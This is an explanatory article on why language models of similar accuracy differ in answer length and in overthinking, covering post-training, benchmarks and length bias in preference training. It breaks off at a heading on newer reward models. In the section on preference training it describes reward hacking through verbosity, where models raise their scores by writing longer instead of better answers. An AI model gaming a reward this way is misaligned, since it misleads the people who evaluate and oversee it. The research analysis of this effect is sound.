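# Why language models of similar capability differ in answer length and in overthinking trick questions

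## Post-training, answer length and trick questions explained

People usually compare large language models by how many test questions they answer correctly, but two models with the same score can behave very differently. One may answer a simple question in a word while the other writes a page, and only one of them may answer a trick question correctly. These differences can come from the late stages of training or from the settings people use to run the models.

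Take a short question: a farmer has 17 sheep and all but nine die. How many are left? Below are two constructed replies.

> Nine.

> Let me work this out. The farmer starts with 17 sheep. If nine die, that leaves 8. Wait, the question has "all but nine", so nine is the number that survive. But could "left" include the dead ones still lying in the field? That would make 17. No, that seems unlikely. Let me check again: 17 minus 8 is 9. The answer is nine.

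Both are correct, so a test that compares only the final answer with a key gives them the same score.

Psychologists use questions like this to see whether people check their first impulse, which here is to subtract. In *Developing A Cognitive Reflection Test for School-Age Children*, 90% of adults correctly answered a version with five sheep, of which all but three run away, while 76% of children gave the tempting wrong answer. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, wanted new questions partly because many subjects had already seen the standard ones. This problem is larger with language models, because a model that answers "nine" may have worked it out or may have seen the riddle many times in training.

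### How a model learns to answer

Developers first train a model, called a base model, to predict text. They split a very large body of writing into tokens, which Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes as short chunks, often only a few characters long, and adjust the model until it predicts the next token well. Given the sheep question, a base model might continue with the answer, or with another riddle, as a web page of riddles would.

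Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining and turns the base model into an assistant with a style. In the simplest form, developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict those replies. The model learns to answer small questions the way the examples do, whether in a word or with a worked solution.

Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers often use these judgements to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the assistant to raise its scores. This can produce long answers even if nobody asks for them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones, so a model trained to match the average of many judges tends to become wordier.

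In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This doesn't require judging style. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe training on example answers and then using this kind of reinforcement learning as the dominant method for building reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model from 2025. They also report that this reinforcement learning brings out long chains of reasoning in which the model goes back over its own work. If the reward depends only on the final answer, both sheep replies get the same reward. The short one gains an advantage only if developers add something like a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer outputs.

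After training, people can still change how much a model writes. The system prompt contains instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message, such as an instruction to reply in one sentence. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's guide for developers lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", but the available levels and the default depend on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, defaults to "medium" and does not accept "none". Comparing two models at their defaults therefore also compares their default effort settings.

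### What "long" can mean

Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called reasoning tokens, before they write the answer that the user reads. OpenAI hides these tokens from users of its API but bills them as output. In an example from a post on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 tokens. OpenAI says a single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If a developer sets the token limit too low, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the developer then pays for a reply with no visible answer.

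A complaint that a model is "too long" may therefore be about its visible answer or its reasoning. A long answer takes more time to read. Long reasoning costs money and makes the user wait, though the user may see none of it. If all the hesitation in the second sheep reply had stayed in the hidden reasoning, users of both models would have read "Nine".

Length can also mean the number of steps an agent takes. An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to search files or run programs, until it finishes a task. It may take fifty steps with hardly any reasoning between them. Hu and colleagues describe the reverse, "analysis paralysis", in which an agent makes increasingly complicated plans and carries out none of them. Equally accurate models can differ on any of these kinds of length, and a model that is brief on one may not be brief on the others.

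### Verbosity and overthinking

Verbosity is length beyond what a correct and sufficient answer needs. How much is enough depends on who is asking. For example, a child who answered "eight" needs a sentence explaining what "all but nine" means, but most adults don't.

Overthinking is reasoning that continues without improving the answer, or that makes it worse. Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink It*, give the example of a model that writes out a full chain of reasoning for "What is 2 + 3?". *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) shows a model deliberating at length over 1 raised to the power of 2^235423523, even though 1 to any power is 1.

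To measure overthinking, researchers need to know when a model could have stopped. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's reasoning into steps and forces the model to answer after each one, using only what it has written so far. Any reasoning after the first step that yields the correct answer counts as overthinking. It is classed as verbose if the final answer is correct and harmful if the final answer is wrong. On VMCBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the model MM-Eureka got 76.4% right when it decided for itself when to stop. It would have got 86.0% right if it had always stopped at the first correct answer. The difference of 9.6 points is its rate of harmful overthinking.

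Nobody could stop the model there in practice, because finding τ requires the answer key. Luck could also distort the results, since a model forced to answer twenty times will sometimes guess correctly, and the method then counts its later error as a lost solution. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should inflate the rate most on multiple-choice questions, but they found harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form cases and only 11% of multiple-choice ones. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, since a model also gets several chances to be right on free-form questions. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a more reliable reference point. It samples the answer repeatedly at each cut and takes the shortest stretch of reasoning that reaches the highest share of correct answers. It then reports wasted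 length and lost accuracy separately.

The waste appears to be common. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to judge where the correct answer first appeared, which was typically in the first third to half of the reasoning. But length alone is a poor sign of waste, because hard problems need long reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared reasoning of similar length by a small Nvidia model on competition mathematics, and found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong attempts than in right ones.

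### Four kinds of trick question

A hidden-constraint question has an obvious answer that fails because of an unstated condition. For example, someone might ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, without mentioning that the car has to be there too. A good answer picks the option that meets the condition and briefly states the condition.

A missing-premise question leaves out a fact needed to answer it. An invented example is "A farmer has some sheep and nine die. How many are left?" A good answer points out that the starting number is missing and asks for it. Many reasoning models notice the gap. According to Hu and colleagues, they often do so early, but then repeatedly doubt themselves and speculate about what the user meant.

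An altered familiar riddle looks like a well-known puzzle, but a changed detail means the remembered solution no longer fits. The Decoder reported on one such riddle in 2024, when GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model. A farmer wants to cross a river with two chickens, in a boat that holds one person and two animals. A good answer is "one crossing", but models sometimes proposed five, as if some of the cargo could not be left together, as in the original wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) systematically tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they recited the original solution.

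Finally, some plain questions only look like tricks. "What do you call a fly without wings?" is a joke whose answer is "a walk", but the answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", and a good reply gives just that without looking for a pun. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) presents 97 such questions, made by editing known puzzles until the answer was obvious. It reports that leading models of the time did well on the hard originals and poorly on the easy versions.

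These kinds overlap. The fly question is both an altered riddle and a plain question, and the better label depends on whether the model gets it wrong by recalling an old answer or by inventing a new trick. The sheep question that opened this section is none of these kinds in its usual form, because the text contains every fact and only the phrasing misleads. The version "a farmer has 17 sheep and nine die" is an altered riddle, and its answer is eight.

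### What "similar capability" can mean

Similar capability often means an equal score on one test. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar overall scores can hide large differences by question type. The study tested nine models and 100 people on 30 genuine riddles and 30 matched versions with the trick removed, including the fly question. Each person saw six items. The models averaged 67.9% overall and the people 65.8%, but the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the plain versions right, while the people got 50.5% and 80.5%.

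Individual models also differed much more on the plain versions than on the genuine riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.7% on the riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0%, but on the plain versions they scored 34.6% and 86.0%. Thirty pairs is a small set, but a difference of about fifty points is still hard to attribute to the choice of riddles. The team ran the models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the result applies to quick answers and not to long deliberation.

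"Similar capability" can also mean an equal composite index, a single number that combines several tests. An index covers more abilities than one test does, but it hides more differences between models. For example, a model that scores 90 on one test and 50 on another has the same average as a model that scores 70 on both. "Similar capability" can also mean that two models share a base model. In that case, they learned the same things from the same text, so any differences between them must have arisen after the base model was trained.

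### Why causes are hard to pin down

That last sense is the useful one for finding causes. Lambert asked two openly released Tülu 3 models, built on the same base, what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, and prints their answers. The model trained on example answers wrote four paragraphs. The model that had also gone through preference training gave similar information at nearly twice the length, with a numbered list, bold labels and headings for applications and challenges. Its answer was longer even though the preference training included a control on length. One pair of answers is weak evidence of the effect's size, but the shared base makes the comparison clean, and researchers who have both models can repeat it on thousands of questions.

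Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can explain how training made its answers longer or shorter than a competitor's. Anthropic's notice, since replaced by a newer version, lists the kinds of training used for Claude. Human reviewers judge responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the model is also trained on examples of appropriate outputs. The notice leaves out the examples, the reviewers' instructions and the weight of each stage, all of which an explanation would require.

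Fascendini and colleagues tested memorisation by giving each model the opening 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the more often it got the plain version wrong. But memorisation does not explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the plain versions, because each recited 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The published evidence does not identify the cause of this difference.

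Even a company that knows how it trained a model may struggle to trace a habit to one part of the training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, says that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of itself. A habit of long answers could therefore be a side effect of training for something else, such as caution. Outsiders can test the effects of a commercial model's system prompt or effort setting by changing them and comparing the answers. They can't do this with the examples, preferences and rewards used in training, because they have access only to the finished model, which combines the effects of all three.

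## How far equally accurate models differ in length

Outsiders can at least measure the differences by giving several finished models the same questions and comparing the lengths of their answers. One way to hold accuracy equal is to choose questions so easy that nearly every model gets them right. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, running 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply.

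### Extra text in short answers

For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest reply that they judged correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The score on a prompt is the number of characters that a model writes beyond this minimum:

excess = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the model's visible answer and B is the length of the minimal reply. Reasoning tokens and the symbols that produce bold type and headings don't count. A reply no longer than B scores zero.

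The prompts fall into three categories. Sixty are nearly empty, such as "help" or a bare "42", and usually need only a short clarifying question in reply. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command. The team took each model's median excess in each category and averaged the three medians.

The average ranged from 22.7 extra characters for GPT-3.5-turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. The GLM-4.5 figure is uncertain by almost 500 characters either way, so the sixtyfold range is only a rough estimate. But leading models of late 2025 also differed widely. The average was 87 extra characters for GPT-5.2, 97 for Claude Opus 4.5, 226 for Gemini 3 Pro and 426 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

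One of the factual questions was "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5-turbo answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the planet's diameter in miles and kilometres and compared it with Earth. Gemini 3 Pro added three bullet points. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote four, including one on the Great Red Spot, and then a closing sentence that repeated the answer. The additions were correct but not needed to answer the question.

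The least verbose of the 76 models was released in 2023. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation between release date and excess length was only 0.21, so a model's age is a poor predictor of its verbosity. A model's average can also hide large differences between types of prompt. GPT-5 had the lowest excess of any model on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but wrote 272.5 extra characters on the nearly empty prompts. Grok 4 wrote only 2 extra characters on the coding prompts and 248 on the factual ones.

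The benchmark doesn't measure correctness, so a short wrong answer would get a perfect score. Borisov and colleagues argue that the factual and coding prompts are trivial for any model trained as an assistant, which is probably close to true. The minimal answers are also a matter of judgement. For the freezing point of water, the paper gives "0°C" in one table and "0" in another. That difference hardly matters, but a bare command may be too little for someone learning to program. The team also used no system prompt, so a chat product that adds its own may behave differently.

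### Correct answers per thousand tokens

On harder questions, models make mistakes and do most of their writing before the visible answer. A fair comparison then has to include both accuracy and reasoning. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use token efficiency, the number of correct answers per thousand tokens generated:

E = 1000 × P(correct) / mean tokens

The team measures efficiency by dividing a model's total correct answers by its total tokens, including both the reasoning and the final answer. If they instead calculated efficiency for each question and averaged the results, a few short lucky guesses could dominate the average.

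Their main test is CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people and then lists between 20 and 250 changes, such as "the people wearing green socks put on a red hat". The model has to work out one person's final state. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate on these puzzles:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 75% |
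| Mean tokens per puzzle | 6,232 | 14,416 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.122 | 0.052 |
| Runs finished within the token limit | 98% | 77% |
| Correct answers among finished runs | 78% | 97% |
| Tokens per unit of work | 24.4 | 53.0 |

The efficiencies follow from the first two rows: 1000 × 0.76 / 6,232 is about 0.122 for o4-mini, and 1000 × 0.75 / 14,416 is about 0.052 for the other model. So o4-mini was about 2.3 times as efficient, almost entirely because of the difference in length. The difference in accuracy contributes a factor of only 1.01.

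The next step is to split accuracy in two. A model that reaches the token limit gives no answer, so its accuracy equals the share of runs it finishes multiplied by the share of finished runs it gets right:

E = 1000 × P(finished) × P(correct if finished) / mean tokens

The two models reached about 75% in very different ways. o4-mini almost always finished but got about a fifth of its finished puzzles wrong. Gemini was almost always right when it finished, but it hit the token limit on nearly a quarter of the puzzles. The limit was 32,768 tokens for the puzzle and the output together. With a higher limit, Gemini might have been clearly more accurate than o4-mini, while using even more tokens.

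Truncation also explains part of Gemini's high average, because the runs that hit the limit are very long. The published averages imply that more than a third of Gemini's tokens went into runs that it never finished. But even in runs that ended with a correct answer, Gemini used 11,817 tokens on average, compared with 5,532 for o4-mini. The two models didn't solve exactly the same puzzles, but that difference is unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

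The last row of the table adjusts for the size of the puzzle. Kaiser and colleagues count the conditions that a solver must check to follow the one relevant person, plus the changes that affect that person. Dividing a model's tokens by this amount of work gives its overhead. Mean length then breaks down as follows:

mean tokens = mean work × mean overhead × κ

The factor κ is above 1 if a model uses more tokens per unit of work on larger puzzles, and below 1 if it uses fewer. It was 0.52 for o4-mini and 0.55 for Gemini, so both used fewer tokens per unit of work on larger puzzles to about the same degree, and the difference between them is in overhead.

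Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 48% and 51% on CogniLoad, but their mean output length ranged from 3,980 tokens for GLM-Z1-32B to 12,013 for Phi-4-reasoning. Two of the five, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, come from Alibaba and are about the same size. Both scored 50%, but QwQ-32B used almost twice as many tokens.

Some of this length is overthinking. Kaiser and colleagues estimated how much by cutting each correct run at the first point where a program could extract the right answer from the text. This would raise the median model's efficiency by about 30% on CogniLoad, but by less than 1% on each of three other tests. These savings are much smaller than the twofold and threefold gaps between models, which suggests that the models with longer outputs mostly take a longer route to the answer. But the method misses runs in which the model could have answered before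 it wrote the answer down. Caldarella and colleagues could detect such cases because they forced models to answer at every step.

### Wordiness carries over from test to test

Kaiser and colleagues checked whether models that are wordy on one test are also wordy on others, which would suggest that length doesn't depend mainly on the test. They ran 14 open-weight models on CogniLoad and three other tests: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), ProofWriter (logical deduction) and ZebraLogic (puzzles in which clues determine who owns what). They ranked the models on each test by accuracy and separately by overhead, and compared the rankings across tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models come in the same order on two tests, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

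| Pair of tests | Accuracy | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Median | 0.34 | 0.73 |

In the study, a model's relative wordiness usually carried over from one test to the next more reliably than its relative accuracy did. Each model seems to have its own typical rate of tokens per unit of work and to keep that rate from arithmetic to logic puzzles.

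The exception is GSM8K and ZebraLogic, where the accuracy rankings agreed better than the overhead rankings. The estimates are rough because they come from only 14 models. Four of the six accuracy correlations have 95% intervals that include zero. None of the overhead intervals do, but the one for ProofWriter and ZebraLogic starts at 0.02. Most of the models also belong to three families (DeepSeek's distilled models, Qwen3 and Phi-4). Models in a family may share habits because they share training, so the sample amounts to fewer than 14 independent cases.

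The result also depends on how work is measured. The four tests measure it in different units, such as steps in a solution or depth of a proof. To get a common measure for the table above, the team ranked the models on each test by token efficiency and set the work in each question to the number of tokens used by the highest-ranked model that got it right. With each test's own measure, the result is weaker but still holds, as the median correlation for overhead falls from 0.73 to 0.58 and overhead beats accuracy in four pairs instead of five.

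A model's average overhead is stable, but the factor κ, which describes how overhead changes with the size of the question, carried over poorly, with correlations ranging from −0.35 to 0.81. A model's average wordiness therefore isn't good evidence that it will be especially wordy on hard questions, or on easy ones.

The result also doesn't show that a model with long reasoning writes long visible answers or takes many steps as an agent. For example, a September 2025 version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had the second-lowest excess of the 76 models in YapBench, at 45 characters. But when researchers ran Kimi K2 as a coding agent, it used more tokens than any of the seven models they compared it with.

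### Coding agents

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from 2025 on the same 500 real programming problems. Each model used the same agent software and attempted every problem four times. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

The models weren't equally accurate overall, but all eight solved 230 of the problems and all eight failed another 100. Within each of these groups accuracy is identical, and the ranking of the models by token use stayed about the same in both. So the models that used more tokens didn't do so merely because they solved harder problems. Token use was higher on the failed problems, but the increase varied by model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the problems they all failed than on those they all solved, while Kimi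 K2 used about two million more.

Most of these tokens are text that the model read rather than wrote, because an agent rereads the whole history of its work at every step, including the files it has opened. The number of steps therefore affects the total far more than the length of any one message. On the problems that all eight models solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited files less often. In the models that used more tokens, including Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, about half of these actions were on a file that the agent had already opened or edited.

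### Hard mathematics and everyday tasks

Newer models differ in similar ways. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested models on 113 mathematical problems, all but ten of them unsolved by people when the team collected them. Four models solved three problems each, with very different average lengths:

| Model | Problems solved | Mean output tokens per problem |
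|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 22,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 48,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 61,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80,300 |

Claude Opus 4.6 used 3.6 times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro to reach the same score. Both models ran at their highest reasoning effort, so different default settings don't explain the gap.

However, three solved problems are weak evidence that the models are equally capable, especially with only one attempt per problem. Each model failed on 110 problems, so the averages mostly reflect how long a model works before it gives a wrong answer or gives up. The gap was smaller in successful attempts, where Gemini 3.1 Pro used 16,300 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 43,800. The best model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Max" setting, solved 13 problems with an average of 37,100 tokens, fewer than three of the four models in the table.

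Everyday tasks need far fewer tokens, but the differences remain. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports daily tests from the second half of August 2026 on tasks such as identifying birds in photographs, finding routes on transit maps and decoding ciphers. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 were about equally accurate, but Claude Fable 5 used fewer than 1,000 output tokens on average and Kimi K2 used more than 3,000. Cohere's Command A+ used over 10,000 and got only 47% right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 73%, and used about as many tokens as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored below 50%.

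Answer length directly affects these accuracy figures. The prompts demanded a bare answer, and the team marked a correct answer as wrong if the model added any other text. The team reports that Anthropic's models often added text, so Claude Fable 5 may have known more of the answers than its score suggests. If so, it and Kimi K2 were equal at giving correct answers in the required format, but not at the tasks themselves.

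### Why token counts are hard to compare

Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat a long word as a single token where another cuts it into three, so two models could write the same text and have different token counts. If one tokenizer produced 30% more tokens than another from the same ordinary English, its model would look 30% wordier even when the answers were identical.

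Counting characters avoids this, which is why Borisov and colleagues do it. Kaiser and colleagues recalculated their efficiency rankings with characters in place of tokens and got almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and no model moving more than one place. Different tokenizers are therefore unlikely to explain twofold or threefold gaps, but they could easily explain a gap of 10% or 20%. However, outsiders can only count characters in text they can see. If a company hides its model's reasoning, they have to rely on the token count the company reports.

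Token counts also don't translate directly into money, because prices per token differ. Kaiser and colleagues paid $23 to run o4-mini on about 1,400 puzzles and $307 to run Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same number, which was 13 times as much money for 2.3 times as many tokens. Token counts don't translate directly into waiting time either. On GSM8K, ranking the models by correct answers per second gave a very different order from ranking them by correct answers per token, with a correlation of 0.27.

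### When extra length buys accuracy

The shorter model is not always the better one, because token efficiency can rank a more accurate model lower. On CogniLoad, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 92% right with 6,897 tokens per puzzle, and its o3 got 89% right with 5,869, so o3 is more efficient. But GPT-5 solved about three more puzzles in every hundred, and used roughly 34,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, about five times what o3 used per correct answer. That many extra tokens would be excessive for a trivia question but may be well justified for an engineering calculation.

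Longer answers look most justified in engineering calculations. *THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) tested six models on 293 thermodynamics problems at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, which asks for properties such as the enthalpy of steam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.4%, although Claude used about 12,000 tokens per question. On the hardest level, which asks models to analyze complete power and refrigeration cycles, Claude scored 93.6% using up to 53,000 tokens, while Gemini scored 87.5% using under 3,000. The overall scores, 94.1% for Claude and 92.5% for Gemini, don't show the difference in length or the six-point gap on the hardest level that may be related to it.

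The twentyfold gap in tokens is probably exaggerated, because Düzkar could count reasoning tokens only where a company's interface exposed them. In the mathematics study by Wang and colleagues, the gap between the same two models was 3.6-fold. Across all six models, the correlation between tokens and accuracy rose from 0.07 on the easiest level to 0.29 on the hardest, which is still weak.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that extra reasoning is useless. Hard questions make models write more and fail more often, which can hide any benefit of the extra writing. Kaiser and colleagues found that finished wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones, and 1.86 times as long for GPT-5. This doesn't show that GPT-5 got those puzzles wrong because it thought for too long.

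Comparing runs of the same model on the same problem removes differences in difficulty. Bai and colleagues sorted each coding agent's four runs on a problem from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the most expensive runs contained many more repeated visits to the same files. Extra work therefore seems to have helped these agents only up to a point, but some runs may have become long because the agent was already stuck. To find out what extra reasoning does, researchers have to vary the amount while keeping the model and the questions the same.

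## How example answers and human preferences set answer length

When one model answers "Jupiter" and another adds four bullet points, the difference probably comes from two stages of post-training. Developers give the model example answers to copy in one stage and train it on preferences between answers in the other. Researchers can study each stage in open models by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

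### Copying length from examples

For every token of an example reply, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token the writer actually used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to lower:

loss = −(1/|y|) × Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens of y)

Here y is the example reply, |y| is its number of tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for length or correctness, but the model still learns length because it has to predict the token that ends each reply. If the examples answer trivia questions in one word, the model becomes likely to stop after one word, or to start a list there if the examples do.

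A model can learn to match the length of good solutions without learning the skill behind them. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports on models trained on OpenR1-15K, a dataset whose solutions are long monologues. The model trained with the standard method closely matched the dataset's length and tone. Its answers were longer and substantially less accurate than those of models trained with the other methods tested.

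Style can also change while the content stays much the same. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), researchers wanted a small Llama model to sound conversational, which they defined as scoring at least 60 on a standard reading-ease test. Prompting the model for this tone didn't work, but training it on example answers quickly did. The trained model's answers also became closer in meaning to the expected ones. Larger models follow instructions about tone better, so prompting may work for them.

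Developers may need few examples to set a model's style. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites an earlier finding that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. If a thousand examples are enough, the habits of a few writers can set the model's default answer length. The guide also advises developers to mix one-sentence replies with replies of several paragraphs.

*What Broke & Why* points out, however, that copying can only teach what someone can demonstrate. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either, and preference training uses these judgments.

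### From a slight preference to a habit

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train a reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

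Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Only the gap between them matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose that A and B are equally good, but A is longer and wins 60% of the time. The gap is then

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The next step is to train the assistant to raise its reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for where this training ends if it works perfectly:

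new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The larger the number β, the more strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7. An assistant that used to write the longer answer half the time would then write it 98% of the time, although judges rejected it in four cases out of ten. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 2.25, and the assistant would write the longer answer 69% of the time.

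This example assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, though it has only a limited number of noisy choices to learn from, and that training reaches the ideal end point, though real training stops well before it. It also ignores differences in quality between answers, which can outweigh a small advantage for length. Finally, the formula gives each answer one score, as if all judges had the same taste. If 60% of judges always wanted the long answer and 40% always wanted the short one, the data would look the same as if every judge chose the long answer 60% of the time, but the trained assistant would annoy a large minority. The factor of 57.7 therefore shows how training can turn a slight preference into something close to a rule, but it isn't a forecast.

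### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models already trained on example answers and gave them preference training on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes as the preferences. RLCD contains conversations for which a model was told to write both a better and a worse reply.

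| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean tokens before preference training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The team separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only about 2% of the reward gain came from improvement among answers of similar length. Almost all the rest came from the model writing longer answers. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run that held the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%.

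The team then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length. The last two rows of the table show how often each trained model beat the model it started from, according to a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models. The formula did about as well as the reward models that had learned from preferences.

The judges may well have favoured length to some extent, but training a model on length alone must have changed more than the length of its answers. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the term holding the model near its earlier behaviour prevented empty repetition, so the model had to reach the length target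 with more descriptive text. The experiment shows that these reward models had learned little that a length target couldn't replace, but it doesn't show that extra words alone win.

The reward models seem to have learned to favor length because it was an easy pattern to learn. On most training pairs, they never became confident about which answer was better. Where they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one. Length is also easy for the assistant to produce. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it is easier to raise a score through surface features such as verbosity than through better reasoning.

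Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where the model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting length, and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model only 52.6% accurate, barely above chance. On RLCD, the reward still rose strongly with length after balancing. These were small models trained with the methods of 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models, but later researchers have also struggled to remove the bias cleanly.

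### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, lowers the following loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the probability that the assistant gives to an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, and σ turns any number into a probability. The term β log(π/π₀) replaces the reward. In the 60% example, the loss is lowest when the difference inside the brackets is 0.405. With β = 0.1, this again raises the odds of the longer answer 57.7-fold, so training without a reward model still pushes the assistant towards longer answers.

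*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a set of conversations from Anthropic and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). But the trained model's answers were twice as long on average, far longer than was typical of the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as the formula predicts.

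A length difference of 5% or 8% in the data thus became a doubling. One likely reason is that pairs in which, for example, a 79-token answer usually beats a 75-token answer contain little evidence about whether a 160-token answer would be too long.

Park and colleagues corrected for this by adding α(|chosen| − |rejected|) inside the brackets, where the bars stand for length in tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the model less than it would without the correction, and it changes the model more when the chosen answer is shorter. The corrected models' answers stayed much closer to their original length. Compared with uncorrected models whose answers were about equally long, the corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries.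 GPT-4 judged the answers, and its known bias toward longer ones can't explain a gain between answers of about the same length.

### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

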